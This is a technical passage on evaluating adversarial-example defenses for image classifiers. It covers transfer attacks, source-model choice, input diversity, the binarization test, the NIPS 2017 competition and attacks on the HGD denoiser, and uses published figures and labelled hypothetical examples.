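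Transfer depends on both the attack's confidence on the source and how useful its direction is on the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled the source on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. But VGG-16, a second undefended network, misclassified only 36.5% of the I-FGSM examples, compared with 54.6% of the FGSM examples. A deep network's gradient changes as the attack alters the image, and many small steps can exploit details that only the source has. The attack then gains confidence on the source while its direction becomes less useful on the target. Momentum and averaging help limit this.

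### Choosing the source model

In the linear example, the source determines θ. The undefended baseline is a natural first choice of source when the defense is a separate component, because it has the same weights as the classifier behind that component. Carlini broke Sabre's third version with this kind of source.

The undefended baseline is a poor source of transfer attacks when the defense changes the weights. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images at ε = 4/255, while PGD run directly on the defended network fooled it on 32.2%. Matching the architecture is therefore not enough to make a transfer attack strong.

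Another option is to train a second model in the same way on the same data. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, such a copy was a much stronger source than one trained only on natural images. But if the training method caused the target to mask its gradients, the copy probably masks its gradients too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a single-step-trained network, IRv2-adv, using another single-step-trained network, v3-adv, and three undefended networks as sources. Although v3-adv's training was the most similar to the target's, it was the weakest source, leaving the target with 74.3% accuracy, compared with 69.0% to 69.7% for the others. An evaluator should therefore check that the attack breaks the copy before using the copy to judge the target.

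#### Matching robustness

A network trained on iterative adversarial examples avoids this problem if its gradients are sound, and it makes a better source against other robust networks. Djilani and colleagues compared two sources of the same architecture, one adversarially trained and one ordinary. One target was a Swin-L, among the most robust ImageNet classifiers available to them. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the source's skip connections, changed 0.53% of this target's labels when run on the ordinary source and 8.16% when run on the robust one. Across attacks and robust targets, the robust source raised the success rate by about 6.4 points on average, although LGV and one other attack did not benefit consistently.

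AutoAttack changed 26.0% of the Swin-L's labels. A white-box attack as strong as AutoAttack would have to lose 98% of its strength before GHOST beat it using the ordinary source, or about 69% using the robust source. The robust source makes the comparison much more sensitive, but the comparison could still miss a serious fault in the white-box attack.

For robust targets, changing the source model can matter more than improving the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested transfer attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With an ordinary source model, PGD succeeded 0.4% of the time, and OPS, the strongest specialised transfer attack in the study, succeeded 2.2% of the time. PGD succeeded 6.8% to 7.4% of the time with a robust source model of a different architecture.

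The best source for an undefended target is less clear. On an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, GHOST changed 49.4% of the labels from the ordinary source and only 18.0% from the robust one. But Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found the opposite at ε = 16/255. They used ResNet-50 sources that differed only in the budget used for adversarial training, and attacked an undefended Swin-B:

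| Source's training budget | Target's error rate, MI-FGSM | Target's error rate, MI-FGSM with input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

A slightly robust source was by far the best, and the one trained with the largest budget was little better than an ordinary network. The difference in attack budget may explain part of the disagreement with *RobustBlack*, but the studies also used different models and attacks. An evaluator can't assume that a source that works well at 16/255 will also work well at 4/255. The budget also affects how often attacks transfer. OPS examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended networks on 71.9% of images at 16/255 and on 14.3% at 4/255.

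#### Several sources

With an ensemble, the attacker usually maximises the average loss over K sources:

(1/K) Σₖ L(fₖ(x′), y)

Attacking several source networks together favours changes that harm all of them over those that exploit one network's peculiarities. This does not always help. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked three networks together, the resulting examples were no more effective than those made from the networks individually. A useful alternative is to attack each source separately and count the most damaging result for each input.

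A defense with several parts may need to be tested with a different source model for each part. Djilani and colleagues tested a defense that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second under AutoAttack among the nine defenses they compared, but it did worse than networks with simple adversarial training against MI-FGSM, GHOST and several other attacks from ordinary sources. They suspect the weakness came from its ordinary component, which resembled the sources. Tests using only a robust source might have missed it.

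### When resizing weakens the attack

Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. Evaluators often leave it on because it improves transfer from ordinary networks. Jiang and Chen tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with four undefended targets. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, input diversity raised the targets' average error rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained source, it lowered the error rate from 76.0% to 65.7%.

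Jiang and Chen suggest that an ordinary network's gradient is noisy, so averaging over resized images removes noise. A robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, but resizing still changes its direction. In a separate test of the components, resizing the image reduced success from robust sources by about 9.7 points, and shifting it reduced success by about 2.3 points. Jiang and Chen say they have not established this explanation, and one strongly robust source did not fit it.

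Input diversity might not weaken attacks from a robust source when the target is defended. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a robust source's success against an undefended VGG-16 by 6.8 points but made almost no difference (+0.1 points) against the one adversarially trained target in that comparison. When evaluating a defense, it makes sense to run robust sources both with and without input diversity and keep every successful example.

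The measured error rate can also depend on the attack library. In the same study, MI-FGSM from one robust source to Swin-B gave an error rate of 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with another. The libraries differed in their default step sizes, numbers of iterations and image preprocessing. A 26-point difference could easily determine whether a reversal appears, so "MI-FGSM at ε = 16/255" does not fully describe a transfer attack.

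### Sources for defenses that clean the image

When a defense cleans the image before classification, examples from the bare classifier may fail because the perturbation doesn't survive the cleaning. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares sources with different cleaning steps in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. DDIM, the strongest of these, uses an image generator to add noise to the picture and remove it again in three steps. The targets used the same ResNet-50 behind either JPEG compression or DiffPure, which also adds and removes noise but takes more steps. All attacks had ε = 4/255:

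| Source | Error rate, JPEG target | Error rate, DiffPure target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| Classifier alone | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Classifier behind a mean filter | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Classifier behind a Gaussian filter | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Classifier behind DDIM | 82.2% | 63.6% |

The first three sources barely raised DiffPure's error rate above its rate on unaltered images. With DDIM in front of the classifier, the attacker had to find changes that survived similar cleaning, and most of those changes also survived DiffPure. A simple blur is differentiable and takes little compute, but it approximates a much stronger cleaning step poorly.

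These attacks had the advantage of using the target's own classifier, which an evaluator normally has but an outside attacker might not. The study also tested transfer only within each kind of defense, so it gives no direct evidence on whether examples made against an adversarially trained classifier still work after a defense cleans them.

### A denoiser in front of an adversarially trained classifier

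A hypothetical CIFAR-10 defense passes each image through a denoiser D and then an adversarially trained classifier C. Its designers report 61% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under PGD through both parts, while C alone has 50% under AutoAttack. The extra 11 points could come from D removing adversarial perturbations or from D making the gradient less useful to PGD.

An evaluator could use four sources:

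1. **C without the denoiser.** It has the target's own weights and avoids D's gradient entirely. Its examples should transfer well if D changes images only slightly.
2. **C behind a second denoiser, D′.** The evaluator trains D′ on the same data, makes sure that its gradient works, and chooses one that cleans about as strongly as D. The attacker then has to find changes that survive denoising.
3. **Another adversarially trained classifier.** This guards against the possibility that C masks its own gradients. The evaluator tries models with different amounts of robustness, with and without input diversity.
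4. **An ordinary classifier.** It will probably be the weakest source, but it is cheap and could show that C's adversarial training had failed.

Every attack uses the full budget and the same test images, and the evaluator first confirms that it breaks its own source. Suppose these are the results:

| Attack on the full defense | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD through D and C | 61% |
| Transfer from the ordinary classifier | 82% |
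| Transfer from the other adversarially trained classifier | 69% |
| Transfer from C alone | 58% |
| Transfer from C behind D′ | 47% |
| All five, per-example worst case | 44% |

If the evaluator had used only the ordinary classifier and the other adversarially trained one as sources, they would have seen no reversal. Attacks from C alone produce a reversal of 3 points, and adding D′ widens it to 14. The per-example score of 44% is also below the 50% measured for C alone, so there is no longer any evidence that the denoiser adds robustness.

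If none of the sources had produced a reversal, the evaluator could have checked whether they were strong enough to reveal one. One way is to take C behind D′, for which a working white-box attack is available, and add noise to that attack's gradient until the measured accuracy is 10 points too high. The evaluator then attacks this model from the other three sources. If none of them lowers accuracy more than the weakened attack does, they could have missed a 10-point error in the real defense.

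## Why a defense that passes the comparison may still be broken

When a white-box attack beats the transfer attack, defense papers often conclude that the model's gradients are sound. This doesn't follow from the argument about reversals. A reversal, where the transfer attack does better, proves that the evaluator's white-box attack was not the strongest one, but the usual order proves only that it was stronger than the transfer attacks the evaluator tried. All of these attacks could be far weaker than one that nobody has run yet.

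### Two defenses with the same scores

Take two invented defenses, one fragile and one sound. An evaluator tests each on 1,000 images, all of which it classifies correctly before any attack:

| | Fragile defense | Sound defense |
|---|---|---|
| Images with an adversarial example within the budget | 950 | 500 |
| Images the white-box attack breaks | 500 | 500 |
| Images the transfer attack breaks | 300 | 300 |
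| Images an adaptive attack breaks | 950 | 500 |

Both defenses have 50% robust accuracy under the white-box attack and 70% under the transfer attack, so their results in the comparison are identical. The 50% figure is correct for the sound defense, but the adaptive attack reduces the fragile one's accuracy to 5%. Perhaps the fragile classifier's probabilities saturate on about half of the images, and the adaptive attack avoids this problem by using the logits.

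The order of the scores doesn't depend on how robust the model is. Let v be the share of images that have an adversarial example within the budget, and let s_w and s_t be the shares of those images that the white-box and transfer attacks break. The two robust accuracies are then

1 − v·s_w (white-box) and 1 − v·s_t (transfer)

The first is lower whenever s_w is larger than s_t, whatever the value of v. In the fragile case, v is 0.95, s_w is 0.53 and s_t is 0.32. In the sound case, they are 0.50, 1.00 and 0.60. The evaluator can measure the products v·s_w and v·s_t, but can't work out v from them.

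Comparing the attacks image by image would help only if the transfer attack broke some of the 450 vulnerable images that the white-box attack failed to break.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The exception is when the source model is nearly identical to the target, like the copy of Sabre without its rounding step.

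### Three papers that draw the inference

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, found that their network resisted black-box attacks better than white-box ones, and concluded that it "follows this trend and therefore does not obfuscate gradients". *Stylized Adversarial Defense* took high accuracy on transferred examples as a sign that training reached a solution "without gradient masking". Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, wrote more cautiously that their CIFAR-10 models "do not appear to suffer from the obfuscated gradients problem".

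These are the results each paper reported for its best CIFAR-10 model, with ε at or close to 8/255:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Strongest white-box attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 91.9% | 44.8% | 71.7% |
| *Stylized Adversarial Defense* | 93.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Bender and colleagues | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

#### Restricting the hidden space

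The defense of Mustafa and colleagues trains a network to keep its internal representations of each class close together and far from those of other classes. Its accuracy was 88.8% on PGD examples generated with an ordinary VGG-19, 72.5% on those from an adversarially trained VGG-19, and 71.7% on those from the network of Mądry and his co-authors. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to 49.1% in the same test.

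They had other evidence too. Iterative attacks beat FGSM, and accuracy fell to zero when the perturbation budget was large enough. They also tried an adaptive attack that added the defense's own training loss to the usual one, but it lowered accuracy under PGD only from 46.7% to 44.8%.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues later attacked the same defense in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%. The 32.32% doesn't match any of the three PGD scores in the original paper, which range from 27.2% to 46.7% depending on the training, but whichever version they attacked had almost no robustness.

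FAB uses gradients, so this network's gradients did help an attacker who used them well. Mustafa and colleagues may therefore have been partly right about masking, but the network still lacked the robustness they claimed. An evaluator who finds usable gradients has shown that a gradient attack could work, but their own attack may still have failed to use them well.

The original results contained signs of trouble. Accuracy was 28 points lower under PGD (46.7%) than under FGSM (74.9%), while the gap was about 10 points for the network of Mądry and his co-authors. PGD also took only ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could get no further than the middle.

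#### Stylized adversarial training

The second defense trains on adversarial examples that push an image towards the style, content and class of another image. It makes each example with a single gradient step, so the network could learn to make that step a weak attack, as v3-adv did.

On the defended network, accuracy was 80.7% after 20 iterations of PGD and 78.2% after 1,000, which suggests that the attack had converged. But an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy to 71.8% in only 100 iterations, and another loss might have lowered it further.

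The published tables also include a case where a transfer attack was slightly stronger than the white-box version. MI-FGSM left 81.6% accuracy when transferred from another adversarially trained network, compared with 82.8% when run on the defended network. These two scores don't appear side by side because *Stylized Adversarial Defense* compares the transfer scores with a table that omits white-box MI-FGSM. The difference is weak evidence about the gradients, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was already stronger than white-box MI-FGSM.

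The transfer source was trained with feature scattering, a defense whose original evaluation was also too weak, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. The transferred examples may therefore have come from a network on which standard attacks worked poorly. None of this shows how far the 71.8% is above the true value, but the comparison gives little reason to trust that figure.

#### Diverse directions

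Bender and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which draws some of its weights from a probability distribution each time it runs. During training, they add penalties that spread the network's sensitivity more evenly over the pixels.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the network with two of the penalties had 94.0% accuracy under PGD but only 54.3% on examples from a public repository. The researchers acknowledged that the penalties might be obfuscating gradients. They then added adversarial examples from an ordinary network to the training set. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, at 95.8%, but accuracy on the repository's examples rose to 89.9%, so the gap between the two shrank from 39.7 points to 5.9.

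Bender and colleagues interpret this as the defense generalising better. That may be partly true, but the network had also just trained on transferred examples. Such training can teach it to resist the transfer test without making PGD any better at finding the remaining adversarial examples. A defender could remove a reversal this way without fixing the faulty white-box attack.

Their best CIFAR-10 model had the same kind of training. Even without the new penalties, training on transferred examples raised a Bayesian network's accuracy on the repository's CIFAR-10 examples from 24.5% to 84.3%. We should therefore expect a high transfer score whether or not the gradients were sound.

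A better clue comes from the tests with different budgets. The table compares this model with a Bayesian network that other researchers had trained on PGD examples:

| Budget ε | PGD-trained Bayesian network | Best model of Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| 0.035 | 45.4% | 73.1% |
| 0.055 | 26.9% | 73.0% |
| 0.07 | 18.6% | 73.0% |

The largest budget is almost five times the smallest, yet the second model scored only 0.2 points lower under it. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one and many more, so a working attack should normally find more adversarial examples in it. The flat scores suggest that PGD was failing at the larger budgets, and the transfer comparison did not reveal this.

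### Thirteen defenses with adaptive evaluations

A defense may still be broken even if its paper tests it against an adaptive attack. By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included such a test, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they chose from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. In many cases, the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one.

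One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, the 2020 defense of Xiao and co-authors that Square Attack broke far more often than FAB did. The defense keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the network's predictions change abruptly. Xiao and co-authors designed it this way to make the gradient useless.

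They tested the defense with transferred examples to show that it did more than hide the gradient. They generated the examples on an independently trained copy of the network and called this "the strongest black-box attack". Tramèr and colleagues disagree that it is the strongest, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly inside if they start from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues consider the lack of query attacks the evaluation's biggest weakness.

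Their own first attempt was PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, they saw small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the plateau it comes from, so more steps would not have solved the problem.

The successful attack estimated the average gradient over a wider region. At each of 100 steps, it evaluated the network on 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, or 2 million copies per image in total. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network, and from 13.1% to 0% on the network without adversarial training. The defense had therefore made adversarial training less effective. A transfer attack that succeeded on half of the images would have been consistent with the claimed 50.0%.

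Another of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, shows that a white-box attack can fail even when the gradients are fine. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the logits shift too much in favour of another class. Its designers tested it against an adaptive attack based on EOT, PGD averaged over random noise, and still reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published results.

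The attack optimized for the wrong goal. PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class, and the detector flags the image because noise reduces this confidence. Attacks that minimize the change to the image have the opposite problem, because their examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily pushes them back across it. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that the network classifies about as confidently as an ordinary one.

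Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an unaltered image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z gives the logits. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging this new objective over random noise reduced detection to 0%.

A transfer test with standard PGD would have had the same wrong goal as the white-box attack. Even if the white-box attack had done better, the evaluator would only have compared two attacks designed to find the wrong kind of image.

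### A spiking object detector

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, use the inference for a different purpose. They found that their model failed in an unusual way, and they use the comparison to argue that poor gradients did not cause this. They don't claim that the model is robust.

EMS-YOLO is a spiking neural network that finds and labels objects in photographs. Its units add up their inputs over several time steps and send a binary signal when the total, called the membrane potential, crosses a threshold. Under PGD with ten steps and ε = 8/255, EMS-YOLO still reported 71% as many objects as before the attack, but nearly all of its detections were wrong. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A comparable ordinary detector lost 99.6% of its detections under the same attack, so counting detections alone would have revealed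 the problem in that detector.

APGD with 100 steps removed 89.0% of the detections but, despite being a stronger attack, reduced accuracy slightly less, leaving an mAP of 0.056. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients. They reject the explanation partly because examples transferred to and from EMS-YOLO had little effect, while white-box PGD did great damage.

The transfer result is weak evidence here. If a spiking detector's internal workings are very different from those of the other detectors, examples may fail to transfer between them whether its gradients are good or bad. A spiking threshold, like the staircase quantizer, also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so EMS-YOLO's training replaces that slope with a smooth substitute. An attack that follows gradients through the spikes has to do something similar.

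Kang and Baek offer two other arguments. First, the number of lost detections rose steadily as PGD took more steps. Second, an attack that also disturbed the membrane potentials did better than PGD by 2.4 percentage points on EMS-YOLO, though it did no better on three other spiking detectors. That gain corresponds to only about 0.013 in mAP, while accuracy on unaltered images varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

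PGD almost destroyed the detector's accuracy, so the gradients clearly carried some information. It is uncertain whether the difference between PGD and APGD comes from the spiking design or from how each attack handles the approximate gradient. Kang and Baek acknowledge that they used one dataset, had only one detector suitable for spiking hardware, and used transfer as their only black-box test. They leave query attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

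### What a pass does rule out

A defender can fairly reply that an evaluation has to stop somewhere, and that passing the comparison is still useful because it rules out a white-box attack weaker than the transfer attack. Thermometer encoding and the first MNIST models of Bender and colleagues both failed the comparison.

Sound defenses normally pass the comparison too. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry et al., white-box PGD reduced accuracy more than the transfer attacks did, and AutoAttack later brought accuracy less than 2 percentage points below the PGD result.

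A pass could support a claim about robustness if the evaluator knew the minimum share of vulnerable images that the transfer attack breaks. For the invented defenses, if that minimum were 60%, then 300 broken images would mean at most 500 vulnerable ones, and the 50% score would be right. But the evaluator can't measure this share on a new defense without already knowing which images are vulnerable, so they would have to use a figure from other models.

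The share of the damage that a transfer attack finds on one network can be badly wrong for another. On the network of Mądry and his co-authors, the transfer attack lowered accuracy by 23.1 points and AutoAttack lowered it by 43.3, so the transfer attack found about 53% of the damage. The best transfer attack on the defense of Mustafa and colleagues lowered accuracy by 20.2 points. If that were also 53% of the damage, the strongest attack would lower accuracy by about 38 points and leave a robust accuracy of about 54%, but FAB left 0.71%.

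### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the classifier so that every image has an adversarial example, which sets v to 1 in the notation above. If the attack then finds no adversarial example for an image, it has missed one that exists.

Their binarization test keeps the defended network up to its last layer and replaces that layer with a new one that has only two classes. For most of the defenses in the study, the procedure for each test image was:

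1. Draw 999 random points inside the ε-ball and one at a corner, where every pixel value differs from the original by exactly ε.
2. Run the original image and all these points through the network up to its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new linear layer on these outputs that puts the original and the 999 inner points in class 0 and the corner point in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
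4. Scale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the old ones, and move the decision boundary very close to the corner point.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier. It succeeds if it finds any permitted image in class 1.
6. Try several hundred random points as well, to see how often chance alone would succeed.

The corner point is the planted adversarial example. The attack passes the test if it finds that point or any other permitted image in class 1. If an earlier layer spoils the gradient, it does so in the new classifier too, so an attack that can't work around this should fail the test. The test works for any attack, including transfer and query attacks.

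Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring attacks to succeed on at least 95% of them. The original attacks failed for 11 defenses, including k-Winners-Take-All and the defense of Mustafa and colleagues, whose evaluation had passed the transfer comparison. As the researchers moved the boundary closer to the planted example in the Mustafa network, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time.

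Two of the 13 defenses had not been broken before. One was by Sarkar and co-authors, and the original attack on it succeeded on only 4% of the modified classifiers. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug that let some layers keep updating their running statistics, so the model changed while PGD was attacking it. After they froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

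The other, by Yang and co-authors, tries to detect adversarial images. Testing an attack on a detector takes two versions of the procedure, and the attack has to pass both. In the first, the planted example has to be one that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the second version, the attack therefore has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

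Yang and colleagues had used an attack that did not account for the detector, and it scored 26% and 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with one that also matched the internal features of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 99% on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

#### Where the test goes wrong

Two faulty evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, for a defense called EMPIR, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of its true label. If the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't reveal this bug because its new classifier always classifies the original image correctly.

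The other was the evaluation of feature scattering. Random points alone fooled the modified classifier more than 75% of the time, even after the researchers increased the number of inner points from 999 to 9,999, so the test was too easy to show whether the attack was any good.

A test can also be too hard. More inner points and a closer decision boundary leave less room for adversarial examples, so even a strong attack may miss them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that success rate fails the test. If the attack does reach it but random search does nearly as well at the same setting, the evaluator has learned little about the attack.

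Four of the improved attacks in the study also failed the test, although they had already broken the defenses they targeted. An attack that fails the test can therefore still show that a defense is broken, but the images on which it didn't succeed are poor evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack may exist.

Passing also doesn't prove that an attack will find every adversarial example in the original classifier, which may be harder to attack than the modified one. Zimmermann and colleagues call passing the test only a necessary condition. The test also requires a last layer that the evaluator can replace. They adapted it to an ensemble and to a classifier that compares images with fixed class prototypes, but they expect adapting it to be harder or even impossible for classifiers that use a generative model to work out how likely an image is under each class.

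## Defenses claimed robust because transferred examples failed

Some defense papers don't compare transfer attacks with white-box attacks. They report that the defended model still correctly labels most adversarial examples crafted on another model, and they call the defense robust. This result can support the claim that a model resists attackers who can only transfer examples, but not the broader claim that the model is robust, meaning that few images have an adversarial example within the budget.

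Let T be the set of transfer attacks that such an attacker could run, t₁ to tₙ the ones the evaluator did run, and R(a) the robust accuracy under attack a. Then

true robust accuracy ≤ min R(a) over all a in T ≤ min R(tᵢ) over the n attacks tried

The evaluator measures only the quantity on the right. Better transfer attacks bring it closer to the middle quantity, which the narrow claim is about. But no number of failed transfer attacks shows how far the true value lies below the middle quantity.

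### Iterative examples that did not transfer

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) claimed a kind of robustness they had not tested directly. Their adversarially trained ImageNet network, v3-adv, had 77.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.9% on images altered by a single gradient step towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/255. An iterative version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

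Kurakin and his co-authors measured transfer among four undefended networks to find out whether an outsider could exploit this weakness. They counted only examples that had fooled the network they were made on. Between 47% and 59% of FGSM examples also fooled another network, compared with 9% to 15% of examples from the iterative least-likely-class attack. They concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

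Their conclusion assumes that transferred single-step examples fail to fool v3-adv, and that iterative examples that could fool it fail to transfer. They had tested neither assumption. The single-step score came from attacks that used v3-adv's own gradient, and none of the four networks in the transfer experiment had been adversarially trained. The second assumption was also doubtful given their own figures, because a simpler iterative attack, which just raises the loss, transferred 30% to 46% of the time.

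Tramèr and colleagues refuted the first assumption by testing v3-adv on single-step examples from other networks, which caused more errors than single-step examples made from v3-adv itself. They agreed that iterative examples transferred less well, but this too stopped being true when *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) added momentum to an iterative method specifically to make its examples transfer. The method won both attack tracks of a competition held that year.

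### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition in which teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that a defense can pass all its designer's tests and still fail against an attack the designer did not anticipate. They thought that attacks by independent teams, all trying to win, simulate real security much better than a designer's own evaluation does, though they are less conclusive than a proof.

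The final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet, in batches of 100. For each batch, they randomly set the most an attack could change any pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. An attack had 500 seconds per batch. Attackers could not query the defenses, so they had to craft examples on their own models and hope that these would transfer.

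For a defense d, a set A of attacks and N images, the score was

(1/(|A|·N)) Σₐ Σᵢ 1[d(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

This is the average accuracy over all attacks. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any image, and the published totals imply that 145 of the 156 counted. After the competition, they also computed each defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

| Team | Rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
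|---|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | Denoiser in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| erko | 4 | Median filter in front of adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | Random perturbation of the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 56 | Ensemble Adversarial Training alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Each of the 145 attacks counts for only 0.7% of the score. If the organisers had dropped the attack that reduced the winner to 11.8%, the winner's average would have risen by 0.6 points. A defense that failed on every image under one attack and on none under the other 144 would score 99.3%, even though an attacker could choose that one attack and succeed on every image.

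Weak attacks also raised the defenses' average scores. The organisers describe the targeted attacks as much weaker than the untargeted ones, yet both kinds counted equally towards a defense's score. Averaging over four budgets also raised scores, since some images were changed by at most 4/255.

The competition therefore does not support even the narrow claim for the winning defense. An attacker limited to transfer could have reduced that defense's accuracy to 11.8% by choosing the right submitted attack. The highest score any defense achieved against its worst attack was 53.6%, and even that may overstate robustness, because it does not use the worst attack for each example.

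#### A model that attackers could download

The baseline, entered by Tramèr and colleagues, had done much better in the first development round. It finished first of 70 defenses with 95.3%, the same as the eventual winner's final score. They report that the organisers deliberately chose easy test images, and the baseline classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. After that round, Tramèr and colleagues released the baseline publicly, so competitors could run white-box attacks on it and submit the results. By the final round, its average had fallen to 77.3% and its worst score was 1.9%.

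The release can't account for the whole drop, because the images changed between rounds and the attacks improved. But the network had scored 95.3% against attackers who didn't have access to it, and they gained access when its designers published it.

Moraes put a random perturbation in front of the same network, and accuracy under the worst attack rose from 1.9% to 53.6%. The competitors who had attacked the released network could not see this step, so the improvement does not show what would have happened if they had attacked the whole defense.

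The fourth-placed team, erko, described a similar limit in its own tests. It attacked its adversarially trained networks directly, then passed the resulting images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Most of the attacks no longer worked, but the team pointed out that this was not exactly a white-box attack because it had crafted the examples without the filter.

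The scores also became outdated quickly. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) rebuilt three of the top defenses and tested them together with three baseline networks. The momentum attack that had won the competition succeeded on 66.4% of images on average. Adding input diversity to that attack raised the average to 73.0%.

### White-box access to the winning denoiser

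The winning team's defense was the high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had first trained a network to restore the original pixels of an attacked image. It removed much of the perturbation, but the small remainder grew as it passed through the classifier. At ε = 16/255, accuracy on examples from another network rose from 41.0% to 55.7%, but on examples crafted with the classifier's own weights it stayed at about 14%. They then trained the denoiser on a different loss:

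L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the denoised one, and f_l gives the classifier's values at a late layer l. The denoiser now had to produce an image that the classifier would treat like the original, but it no longer had to restore the pixels.

One version, which matched the classifier's logits, had these accuracies in front of an Inception v3 network:

| Examples crafted on | ε | No defense | With the denoiser |
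|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks, including Inception v3 itself | 4/255 | 14.5% | 75.2% |
| Undefended networks, including Inception v3 itself | 16/255 | 14.4% | 69.2% |
| Undefended Inception v4 | 4/255 | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Undefended Inception v4 | 16/255 | 41.0% | 72.2% |

Liao and his co-authors called the attacks in the first two rows white-box because those attacks used the weights of the classifier behind the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that the attacks should be called oblivious, a term from Carlini and Wagner for an attacker who does not know that a defense is present. None of the attacks used the denoiser's gradient.

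The same kinds of attack, on the same networks, had also produced some of the denoiser's training data, so the first two rows mainly show that the denoiser could remove familiar perturbations from new images. Inception v4 was not used in training, so the last two rows are a fairer transfer test. But the examples made with it were fairly weak, especially at 4/255, where the undefended classifier had 61.2% accuracy.

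In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, using the designers' released code. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 4/255, the smaller of the two budgets in the table. The attack could also make the classifier assign every image to a wrong class chosen in advance.

They did not need BPDA or any other gradient repair, because the denoiser is differentiable and involves no randomness. The earlier tests missed the weakness because nobody had run the attack through the whole defense. A defense with sound gradients can therefore resist transferred examples and still have almost no robustness.

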